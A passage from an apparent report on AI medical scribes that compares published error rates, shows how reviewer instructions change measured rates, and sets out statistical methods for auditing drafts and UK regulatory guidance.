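Editing a draft can be much faster than writing from scratch. In the Seoul experiment, the median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. The physicians had already written up every case once, which must have helped, and their notes were short. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft from a scribe.

Accurate drafts don't always save time, however. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 drafted reports on how well patients with long-term illnesses were following their treatment. They estimated that they changed only 8.3% of the content, and they raised one minor safety concern. But they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no different from writing the report themselves.

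Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. The physician remains responsible for a draft however good it is, and so has to verify all of it. The explanation is plausible, but the study is very small and measured time with a questionnaire instead of timing the work. One physician found using the drafts slower than writing without them, one found no difference, and the third leaned towards saying they saved time.

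Fully verifying a hospital summary could take far longer than writing it. The clinicians who checked statements against patients' records for Chung and colleagues needed nearly two and a half minutes per statement. At that rate, a summary with 30 statements would take more than an hour. The residents at NYU Langone had 13 minutes, including time to read the record. They can't have verified everything, and most doctors on a busy ward can't either.

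A draft reply to a patient may also answer the wrong question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. One was with a 32-year-old woman who took acid reflux medicine and had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician deleted that and asked whether she could be pregnant.

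A physician who has to replace a draft like that has wasted the time spent reading it. The researchers compared drafts with real replies and estimated that training models on physicians' preferences reduced the editing needed by 26%. They have not yet measured how long doctors spend on edits. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to change less than 30% of the text.

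According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in hospital pilots of drafted replies used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measurements of the time saved were inconsistent.

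## Measured error rates and why they disagree

How closely clinicians need to check drafts depends partly on how often the drafts are wrong. Published error rates range from 1.47% to 96.5%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the reviewers, their instructions, the thresholds for counting an error, and the units counted.

The table below lists six of the main studies, roughly from the oldest software to the newest. Two of them have not appeared earlier in this report. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested summaries of emergency visits. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, assessed discharge summaries at a Dutch university hospital.

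| Study | Texts | Tool and date | Unit counted | Who judged | Result | Authors' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visit summaries | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Summaries | Two trainee emergency doctors per summary | Fabrication in 42%, omission in 47%, inaccuracy in 10% | University researchers |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 visit notes | Two commercial scribes, by August 2024 | Errors and notes | Trainee doctors who had read the scripts aloud | 127 errors, in 70% of notes | None declared |
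| Taylor and colleagues | 356 visit notes | One commercial scribe, July–August 2024 | Notes | The physicians who held the visits | Omission in 18%, fabrication in 11.5%, potentially serious error in 5.3% | Staff of the health system piloting the scribe |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 visit notes | A language model in 18 set-ups, published May 2025 | Sentences | Two doctors per note, with a senior clinician to settle disputes | 1.47% of note sentences fabricated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | Scribe vendor |
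| Mehri and colleagues | 292 discharge summaries | GPT-4o inside the hospital's record system, April 2025 | Summaries | Two clinicians per summary, without the patient's record | 6.8% very incomplete, no fabrications noted | None declared |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 visit notes | Three commercial scribes, June and August 2026 | Notes | Two language models, with a third to break ties | Verified error in 31.3% | Sell evaluation tools |

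Only the last row describes products from 2026. The other rows describe older products, so their error rates aren't reliable estimates of what a hospital buying a scribe now will get.

Such figures can go out of date quickly. Among the emergency summaries, 33% of GPT-4's were free of errors, compared with 10% of those from its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The test also caused many of the fabrications, because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 fabrications filled the resulting gaps. In the most dangerous case, GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. A model given a hospital's own unredacted notes would not have those gaps to fill.

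### Who looked, and what they could see

Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether a draft left out anything they would have written themselves. The physicians answered from memory, and doctors may differ on what to include. Physicians scored at least one fault above zero in 32% of the notes.

Only 19 notes, or 5.3%, contained a potentially serious error. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 3.4% to 8.2%. At 5.3%, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts in the pilot would have contained such an error before editing.

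The Dutch reviewers were limited in a different way, because they didn't have the patient's record. They compared each AI summary with the one the patient's own doctors had written, without knowing which was which. They could notice an absurd statement or a contradiction between the two summaries, but they couldn't check a plausible but wrong dose in the AI summary if the doctors' summary gave none.

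Finding no fabrications in 292 summaries suggests a true rate below about 1%, but only if the reviewers would have recognised a fabrication when they read one. The finding about omissions is more informative, because reviewers could notice what an AI summary lacked by comparing it with the doctors' version. Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, most often because they left out part of the clinical course or the management plan. The AI summaries were also shorter, averaging 124 words against the doctors' 204, which left less room for false statements and made omissions more likely.

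Most of this doesn't show in the average scores, since both kinds of summary had a median total of 14 out of 15. But both reviewers said they would trust the doctors' summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%, and both rejected nine AI summaries and none of the doctors'.

In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, Wang and Wang (2026) describe rehabilitation software that cut the median time to complete a discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. Users found it easy to work with, but nine of the 11 summaries sampled for safety had at least one error that a therapist needed to check. Because the sample was so small, the true share of summaries with such errors could be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. Even the low end of that range would matter to a hospital that had looked only at time saved and user satisfaction.

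### From sentences to notes

The 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found looks tiny beside the 11.5% in the Davis pilot, but one is a share of sentences and the other a share of notes. Suppose a note has 30 sentences, about the average in their study, and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication regardless of the others. (They count any unsupported text as a fabrication.) Then:

chance of at least one fabrication = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 0.36

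About 36% of notes would therefore contain a fabrication, roughly three times the share in the Davis pilot. The same calculation works for omissions, but the unit is a transcript sentence, and transcripts averaged 110 sentences.

| | Share of sentences | Average per note | Notes with at least one, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fabrication | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.44 | 36% |
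| Major fabrication | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.19 | 18% |
| Any omission | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 3.8 | 98% |
| Major omission | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 0.63 | 47% |

The omission rate understates the share of clinically relevant sentences that the model left out, because its denominator also includes greetings, small talk and everything else that no note should contain. If a third of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, the model would have omitted about 10% of those relevant sentences.

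However, errors are rarely independent. A noisy recording, a rambling consultation or a poor prompt can produce several at once. If 1.47% of sentences were fabricated, 100 notes of 30 sentences each would contain about 44 fabricated sentences. These would affect 44 notes if each were in a different note, but only about 15 if they came in groups of three. We therefore can't calculate the rate per note from the rate per sentence alone.

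The test of two scribes by Biro and colleagues shows clustering in practice. Its 44 notes averaged 2.9 errors each. If those errors had fallen on the notes at random, about 94% of the notes would have had at least one:

1 − e^(−2.9) = 0.94

In fact, 70% did. Some of the clustering probably came from the scripts. Trainee doctors read each of the 11 scripts four times, twice for each product, so one difficult script could account for four bad notes. This repetition also means that 44 notes from 11 scripts contain less information than 44 notes from separate visits, and a confidence interval that ignored it would be too narrow.

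When errors cluster, a doctor reviewing drafts will find more error-free notes than a calculation assuming independent errors predicts, but the remaining notes will have more errors each. Finding one error is therefore a reason to read the rest of that note more slowly.

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, errors also clustered by set-up. In one experiment, the model broke each transcript into short facts before writing the note. Its 25 notes contained 54 fabrications, compared with nine in 25 notes from an earlier prompt. The experiment produced 28% of the study's fabrications but under 6% of its notes. The researchers abandoned the set-up, but the 1.47% rate still includes its errors. That rate is therefore an average over 18 versions of a system under development, and no clinic used a product with that rate.

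Even studies that count errors per case may not be comparable. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* tested an older model on 14 simulated visits. Two clinical experts listed the key elements of each visit and scored the notes against the list. They found 23.6 errors per case, about eight times the average that Biro's readers found in scribe notes. The models and visits differed, but the lists must account for part of the gap, because readers without a list can overlook omissions that a checker with one would count.

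### The audit of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. Of these consultations, 57 came from the British collection PriMock57 and 45 from the American collection ACI-Bench. The researchers wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C received audio, while Scribe A received transcripts. Scribe A also wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates, so it produced half of the 565 notes.

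Language models then searched for errors and tried to dismiss what they had found:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. On 11 of the readings it looked for one kind of error, such as wrong doses, and on the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated their importance, and the researchers dropped the 7,780 it rated low. Nobody audited those.
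3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each examined the remaining 5,898 beside the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a proposed error if they could at all defend doing so. They disagreed on 812, which GPT-5.4 decided.

The panel of models accepted 618 of the proposed errors, about one in ten. These came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Different readings sometimes found the same mistake, and by one estimate the 618 amount to about 265 distinct errors. The share of notes is the safer figure to quote because duplicates can't inflate it. A model applying a written scale graded 476 of the 618 errors as critical.

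Some errors might not occur in a hospital that connects its scribe to the patient's record. None of the three products had access to a record, and they often made up details that one would supply. One note described a man who said his name was John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". When another patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Products also replaced "yesterday" with a calendar date, based on the day the researchers played the recording.

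Excluding invented names and sexes lowers the share of flawed notes to 27.3%. Also excluding invented dates lowers it to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%). The lower figure is probably the better estimate for a scribe connected to the patient's record, but using it assumes that the record would prevent all of these errors and cause no new ones. Such a scribe might, for example, copy an old medication list into a new note.

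The 31.3% also depends on the mixture of products and consultations:

| Notes | Share with a verified error |
|---|---|
| Scribe A | 21.3% |
| Scribe B | 40.4% |
| Scribe C | 42.3% |
| British consultations with actors | 43.4% |
| Simulated American visits | 28.3% |
| Scripts with planted difficulties | 18.3% |
| Other scripts by the researchers | 13.5% |

If each product had counted equally, the overall figure would have been about 35%. These results can't be used to rank the products, because Scribe A never had to interpret audio. The planted difficulties didn't inflate the total, since the researchers' own scripts produced fewer flawed notes than the existing collections did. Testing a scribe only on tidy scripts may therefore understate its error rate.

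### What two clinicians made of the findings

Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's decisions without knowing what it had decided. Fox received 21 errors that the panel had accepted, mixed with nine it had rejected, and upheld 20 of the 21. Hannah Warren-Miell, a doctor with no other part in the study, received 12 different accepted errors and four rejected ones, and upheld all 12 accepted errors.

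That is good evidence that few of the 618 are false alarms, although the samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals are 77.3% to 99.2% for Fox's sample and 75.8% to 100% for Warren-Miell's.

Both clinicians also judged every rejected error in their samples to be genuine (nine for Fox and four for Warren-Miell). All 13 came from the 1,697 errors that the panel had rated as important but then rejected. If many of the others are also genuine, well over 31.3% of the notes contain an error that a doctor would want to correct.

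Another possible explanation is that the two clinicians tended to agree that anything they were shown was an error, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items. A better test would have included some statements that were certainly correct. In a separate exercise, Fox reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, and he did agree with the panel on all eight for which he gave a verdict.

### The same notes under different standards

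Fox and colleagues then measured how much their instructions had affected the count. They had Claude Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same but used a lenient instruction, which was to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

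| Who judged, and how | Proposed errors accepted | Notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tie-breaker, strict instruction | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The share of notes found to contain an error rose from about a quarter with one instruction to almost all with the other. The model's verdict changed on 902 proposed errors, always from rejection to acceptance.

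The choice of model also affected the measured error rate. Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The full panel flagged the same share as Claude Opus 5 alone, so the second model and the tie-breaker hardly changed the reported rate. A team that followed the published method but used only GPT-5.5 might have reported that more than half of scribe notes were flawed.

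Some of the largest differences between the strict panel and the lenient reviewer were over text under the wrong heading. The panel accepted 4.3% of these proposed errors, and the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. A reviewer can nearly always justify either moving such text or leaving it where it is. Reviewers have less room to disagree about wrong doses and invented facts. Across all the notes, the strict panel accepted 32.2% of proposed errors about doses and other measured values, the highest rate for any type.

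The standard can also change how products compare. Under the strict instruction, the share of proposed errors that the panel accepted was about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places. A hospital that compared one vendor's strict figure with another's lenient figure could easily buy the worse product.

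Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true error rate. The lenient figure, 96.5%, overstates the danger to patients because it includes faults of layout and wording. The strict figure, 27.8%, probably understates it, because both clinicians readily accepted errors that the panel had rejected. The two figures are more useful for showing how much a measured rate can change when the notes stay the same. Researchers at the vendor Augnito saw a similar effect when they loosened their judge's standard for inferences.

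Another vendor's researchers published two error rates for the same notes. Bergman and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, studied 385 simulated consultations in five countries. According to Fox and colleagues, an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, and clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%.

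The automatic reviewer may have been right, in which case the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the flawed notes, or most of its flags may have been false. The first explanation fits the evidence that clinicians overlook many errors in drafts, but clinicians also disagree about which flags are genuine, so both explanations may be partly true. The 24.4% is close to the audit's 24.8% only by coincidence, because the two studies used different products, consultations and reviewers.

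### How common omissions are

The most common type of error also differs between studies. In the test by Biro and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's. In 2025, Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to five products and found that 76.3% of the errors were omissions. The share was 86.3% in the study of ChatGPT-4 but 23.1% in the three-scribe audit.

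The audit's counting method can explain most of that gap. In its search, Claude Opus 5 proposed 1,284 omissions, more than any other named type of error. But the strict panel accepted only 6.1% of these, compared with 24.6% of proposed fabrications. A reviewer can check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but judging an omission requires deciding what the note should have contained. A model told to reject anything it can will usually be able to argue that a missing fact was unimportant. If the panel had accepted omissions at the same rate as fabrications, it would have accepted about 316 from that search instead of 78, and omissions would have been the most common type.

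The panel also excused an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, this was the reason for ten. Other researchers count a fact as missing if it isn't in the section where it belongs.

The products themselves also differ. The same people categorised the errors of both scribes that Biro tested, and the share of errors that were omissions still differed by 29 percentage points.

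The error rates disagree less when both are measured per note. The Davis physicians reported omissions in 18% of notes, and the audit verified omissions in 15.4%. These figures come from different products two years apart, and doctors judged one from memory while models judged the other from transcripts, so their closeness may be partly luck. Omissions made up 23.1% of the audit's errors, which could make them look like a minor problem, but about one note in six or seven had one.

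### Comparisons with clinicians' own notes

Clinicians also make mistakes in their notes. A fair comparison would use the same visits, the same information and the same reviewers, who wouldn't know who wrote each note. The three-scribe audit included no notes by clinicians, so it can't provide this comparison. Its companion paper examined clinicians' notes, but with different instructions, so those results can't be compared with the 31.3%.

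*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair test of unedited drafts. It used recordings of 97 real visits from the scribe vendor Suki. For each visit, Suki's AI scribe wrote one note, and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers from the same field assessed both notes with access to the recording, but didn't know the source of either note. They reported fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

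The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question that counted a harmless inference the same as an invented drug, so the 20% shouldn't be read as the rate at which doctors invent things. The difference of 11 percentage points is more reliable than either rate, since the question was the same for both kinds of note. It applies to one product in October 2024, and to unusually clean recordings, because the researchers could use only 126 of the 930 visits they screened. All the authors have ties to Suki, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's fabrications. The reviewers still preferred the AI note more often (47% to 39%) and scored it higher for thoroughness.

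Clinicians outperformed AI scribes by a much larger margin in a comparison of 11 scribes led by the US Veterans Health Administration. Reddy and colleagues (2026) had the scribes and three clinicians per case write notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know who or what had written each note scored the clinicians' notes higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

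The gap between clinicians and scribes varied greatly by visit. On the modified PDQI-9 quality scale, which has ten items and a maximum score of 50, clinicians averaged 43.8 and scribes 20.3 for a visit about back pain, according to HealthDay. That scribe average is about 2 out of 5 per item, and some products may have produced hardly anything usable from the recording. The averages were 42.2 and 34.8 for chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a heart failure follow-up, as epocrates reports. For contractual reasons, the researchers couldn't report results for individual vendors, so the published results don't show whether the best scribes matched the clinicians.

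These scores measure quality, so they don't show how many errors either side made. Federal Practitioner notes that the clinicians weren't working in real clinical conditions, since they had no patient in front of them and could concentrate on the note. The test is a fair comparison of how well people and software can write up a recording, but it is less fair as a comparison with ordinary practice.

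An Australian study, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), changed that condition and got the opposite result. Two GPs typed their notes on a laptop while they saw four actor patients, and four AI scribes listened to the same consultations. The GPs' notes averaged 38 out of 50, and the AI scribes' notes averaged between 40 and 45. With only four cases, chance could explain the difference in overall scores. The raters also disagreed widely, with one giving the GPs' notes an average of 27 and another giving them 46.

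Some of the GPs' supposed fabrications were probably accurate, because the GPs could see their patients and knew which tests they meant to order. One GP recorded a high body mass index although the conversation had mentioned only the patient's weight. Another note listed a liver function test when the GP had said only that they would "get some blood tests done".

Doctors may well write better notes from a recording at a quiet desk than during a consultation. If so, both studies could be right. For a clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe, the Australian conditions are more realistic, but four cases are too few to rely on.

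### Notes that doctors wrote without a scribe

The best evidence on doctors' ordinary notes comes from visits they did not know were being recorded. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner and colleagues (2020) sent actors with hidden recorders to Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. They compared 105 notes by 36 physicians with the recordings and found 636 errors, with at least one in 90 per cent of the notes. The notes included 181 findings from questions or examinations that had not taken place (an average of 1.7 per note) and left out 455 findings that had come up (4.3 per note).

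In 21 cases the note supported a higher bill than the recording did, and in four it supported a lower one. A doctor's errors can therefore have causes that a scribe's don't, such as pressure to document enough for payment.

Other studies of doctors' notes also found frequent errors. Observers followed nine emergency physicians through 180 visits for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. One of the researchers said in an interview, *How Often Does Doctor’s Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, that about half of the notes' content was inaccurate. The review of systems, a checklist of symptoms, was the least accurate section, correct only 38.5% of the time. Three more physicians withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* covered 49 recorded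 visits. The notes for 31 of them accurately reflected the problems that patients had raised, but most notes left out some part of the visit.

None of this shows that scribes do better. One set of scribe notes had a rate of 27.8% under one instruction and 96.5% under another, and the 90% from the hidden recordings falls between them. Without a common counting method, either could have the lower rate. The same problem affects Asgari and colleagues' report that their best set-ups made fewer major errors than people do, because their human figures (at least one error and four omissions per note) come from an earlier study with different reviewers and rules.

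Nearly all these comparisons also use unedited AI drafts, although patients' records should contain edited ones. Federal Practitioner quotes Taylor Anderson, who led the study of five products, as saying that no current research examines the note after editing, although the NYU Langone study did compare edited hospital summaries. For visit notes, the comparisons with clinicians tested only the draft, so they can't show whether a clinic's records become more or less accurate once its doctors start using a scribe.

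## How much checking is enough before and after release

A hospital has to check its own drafts to find out how often its AI scribe makes errors, because published error rates depend heavily on the product, the consultations and the counting method. The rarer the error it wants to rule out, the more drafts it has to check, and the result holds only until the software changes.

### Ruling out a rare error

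Suppose a hospital will accept a scribe only if fewer than 1% of its drafts contain a serious error, such as an invented allergy. Reviewers check a random sample of n drafts and find none. If the true rate were 1%, each draft would have a 99% chance of being free of serious errors, so the whole sample would be clean with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The hospital needs a sample large enough to bring that probability down to 5% or less. For any rate p:

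n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts contain an error, reviewers need to check 299 drafts and find no errors. Dividing 3 by the number of clean drafts approximates the upper limit on the error rate. For example, 3 ÷ 300 is 1%.

The formula assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, a true error rate of 1% appears as 0.5%, and the hospital needs 598 clean drafts. The physicians who edited replies with planted errors caught only about a third of those errors.

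| Error rate to rule out | Clean drafts needed if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 179 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 898 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 8,986 |

If each draft takes five minutes to check, 299 drafts take about 25 hours, which most hospitals could manage before buying a scribe, and 2,995 drafts take about 250 hours. Testing before release can therefore rule out common serious errors, but a hospital will usually find the rare ones only by continuing to check after release.

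Good products can also fail this test. A scribe with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would produce 299 clean drafts in a row only 22% of the time. By checking more drafts, a hospital can still rule out a rate of 1% after finding one error in 473 drafts, or two in 628. But it has to choose the sample size in advance, because extending the sample after every failure gives a bad product extra chances to pass.

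The drafts also need to be a random selection from separate visits, not repeats of a few scripts.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Software can check every note, but the share it flags is not the error rate, because it misses some flawed notes and flags some sound ones:

flagged share = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

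true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a checker flags 10% of a hospital's notes for omissions. The single prompt that lists the facts and then looks for them detected 36.9% of flawed notes on its benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. With those rates, the estimated share of notes with an omission is (0.10 − 0.062) ÷ (0.369 − 0.062), or 12.4%, which is higher than the share the checker flagged.

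This estimate is uncertain because the false-alarm rate came from only 112 sound notes. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 12%.

| False-alarm rate | Estimated share of notes with an omission |
|---|---|
| 3% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 15.7% |
| 6.2% | 12.4% |
| 8% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 0% |
| 12% | −8.0%, which is impossible |

The detection rate matters less here, since changing it to 32% or 42% moves the estimate only to 14.7% or 10.6%. The underlying problem is that the detection and false-alarm rates are close together, so dividing by their difference, 0.307, multiplies any error in the flagged share by 3.3. A checker with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would multiply it by only 1.1.

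Rates measured on one set of notes may also be wrong for another. The same prompt would flag about 50.5% of real scribe notes, and putting that figure into the formula with the benchmark's rates gives an impossible estimate of 144%. A hospital whose checker was only slightly off would get a believable estimate, with no sign that it was wrong.

### Combining automatic and clinical labels

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids borrowing rates from elsewhere. It uses a small number of clinicians' labels to correct a large number of automatic ones:

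1. The checker labels all of a hospital's notes. Say it flags 10% of 10,000.
2. Clinicians review a random 400 of them without seeing the checker's verdicts.
3. In those 400, the checker flagged 44 (11%) and the clinicians found an omission in 52 (13%). The checker's figure is therefore two percentage points too low.
4. The hospital adds those two points to the 10% for all notes and gets 12%.

The clinicians' labels alone would have given 13%. But the 400 notes happened to include slightly more flagged notes than usual, and the method adjusts for that.

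The gain in precision depends on the checker. The table shows the margin of error (95% confidence) for a hospital where 12.4% of notes have an omission. "Weak" means the benchmark rates of 36.9% and 6.2%, and "strong" means 90% and 2%.

| Method, with 400 notes reviewed | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | ±3.2 points |
| Clinicians and a weak checker | ±3.6 points |
| Clinicians and a weak checker, with its labels given less weight | ±3.0 points |
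| Clinicians and a strong checker | ±1.8 points |

Using the weak checker makes the basic estimate worse than leaving it out. A later version of the method gives unreliable labels less weight, but the weak checker still helps very little. With the strong checker, 400 reviews are as informative as about 1,260 without it.

The method also treats the clinicians' labels as correct. If the clinicians overlook half the omissions, the estimate will be about half the true value, however many notes the software processes.

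### When the model changes

Suppose a hospital checks 150 drafts in June and 149 in August and finds no serious errors. If the vendor kept the same software, the 299 clean drafts rule out a serious-error rate of 1% or higher. If the vendor replaced the model in July, only the August drafts came from the current product, and those 149 rule out only rates of 2% or higher. The checker's detection and false-alarm rates may have changed too, because a new model can make different kinds of mistakes.

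The hospital may not know which situation it is in. Fox and colleagues audited three scribes and could not get a version identifier for any of them. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that regulators designed their rules for products that stay the same, and suggest re-evaluating scribes when the underlying models change.

In their letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the medicines regulator ask English hospital boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". To make those rights useful, a contract could require notice before each change to the speech recognition, language model or instructions, and a version number on every note.

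### Checks after release

A random sample of signed notes and their drafts can reveal problems that nobody anticipated and gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it is slow to reveal a change. If the share of flawed notes doubled from 5% to 10%, a hospital would need about 430 notes from before the change and 430 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 notes a week, collecting the second set would take about five months.

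Reviewers can find dangerous errors sooner by taking extra samples of notes with high-risk content, such as new prescriptions, allergies or children's doses. To estimate the overall error rate, they then have to weight each group's rate by its share of all notes. Suppose 10% of notes contain a new prescription, and reviewers find errors in 12 of 200 such notes (6%) and in 1 of 100 other notes (1%). The overall rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.5%. Combining the samples without weighting would give 13 errors in 300 notes, or 4.3%, which is too high because two-thirds of the sampled notes contain new prescriptions, compared with 10% of all notes.

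Fixed test cases are the quickest way to detect a change. The hospital keeps a set of recorded consultations with agreed facts and runs them through the scribe after every announced update, and perhaps monthly to catch unannounced ones. A scribe may write a different note each time, so the hospital should run each case several times at the start to learn how much the notes normally vary. It should also keep the recordings private so that the vendor can't adjust the product to them. The hospital can turn each serious error in practice into a new case, such as a consultation in which the clinician retracts an order. But test cases only cover problems that somebody has thought of, so they can't replace the random sample.

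The pilot at the University of California, Davis shows how hard it is to keep clinicians involved in checking. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians took a median of only 38 seconds to enter their ratings of a draft. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but the median was 11, despite repeated reminders. The vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. A hospital that wants regular checks should probably pay reviewers for their time and write access to the data it needs into its contract with the vendor.

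Incident reports help, but a low number is not reassuring. Britain's medicines regulator received only five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card system in 12 months, according to data obtained by HSJ and summarised by Patient Safety Learning. Experts said that many providers were unaware of the system or too busy to use it. England's safety investigator, HSSIB, is studying how scribes may contribute to harm in hospitals, and its report is due in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* warns that ways of reporting AI incidents may not be mature enough to identify new risks.

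Patients notice some errors that clinicians miss. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from the public and commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), quotes a patient, also a healthcare professional, who found a misdiagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction.

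In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) cites the Guardian for more cases from the watchdog's August warning. One patient's test result was "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The AI scribe dropped "null", so the patient was told the damage was there. Another summary recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

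People chose whether to send in their stories, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. In its poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the text. Patients in an Imperial College London study wanted organisations to check too, and many called for regular audits and spot checks, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds*.

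### Rules in England

The most detailed official instructions are in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The guidance tells hospitals and GP practices to:

- ask the supplier for evidence of accuracy, including rates of errors and omissions
- complete a clinical safety case and a log of hazards, and confirm that the supplier has met its own safety standard
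- have users review and approve the text before anyone acts on it
- audit notes regularly, and collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer
- check that the scribe works for people with different accents
- review any change in what the product does.

It sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of notes to audit. A practice that checked ten notes a year could say it was auditing them, although finding no errors in ten notes rules out only error rates above about 26%.

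Whether the law treats a scribe as a medical device is a separate question, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) addressed on 29 July 2026. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the answer depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, including its advertising:

| What the manufacturer intends or claims | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
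| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests billing or diagnostic codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but the maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Adds suggested diagnoses or treatments to the summary | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

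A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't help if the maker implies otherwise elsewhere. An invented diagnosis in a note doesn't by itself make an AI scribe a medical device, but the maker is expected to design the product to behave as described. The maker also has to reconsider whether the product is a medical device every time the product changes.

England's rules were previously stricter. In April 2025, NHS England told organisations to use only scribes that the MHRA had registered as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. The trade association techUK welcomed the relaxation of this requirement. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* describes the earlier classification as a cautious interim position and argues that rules should be proportionate to risk, since most scribes are administrative tools.

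The Royal College of Physicians objects that the change leaves clinicians and hospitals with the responsibility, and warns that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently. The MHRA's own examples support the second point, since two scribes with identical functions are treated differently if one has bolder advertising.

The MHRA assumes that a clinician will review the output in all the examples it places outside device law, but experiments suggest that clinicians often miss errors. A wrong dose in a summary can be as dangerous as a wrong suggestion, even if the software has no medical purpose.

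The rules may change again. A national commission on AI in healthcare reported in September 2026, and the UK government has accepted all 44 of its recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

### Rules in the United States

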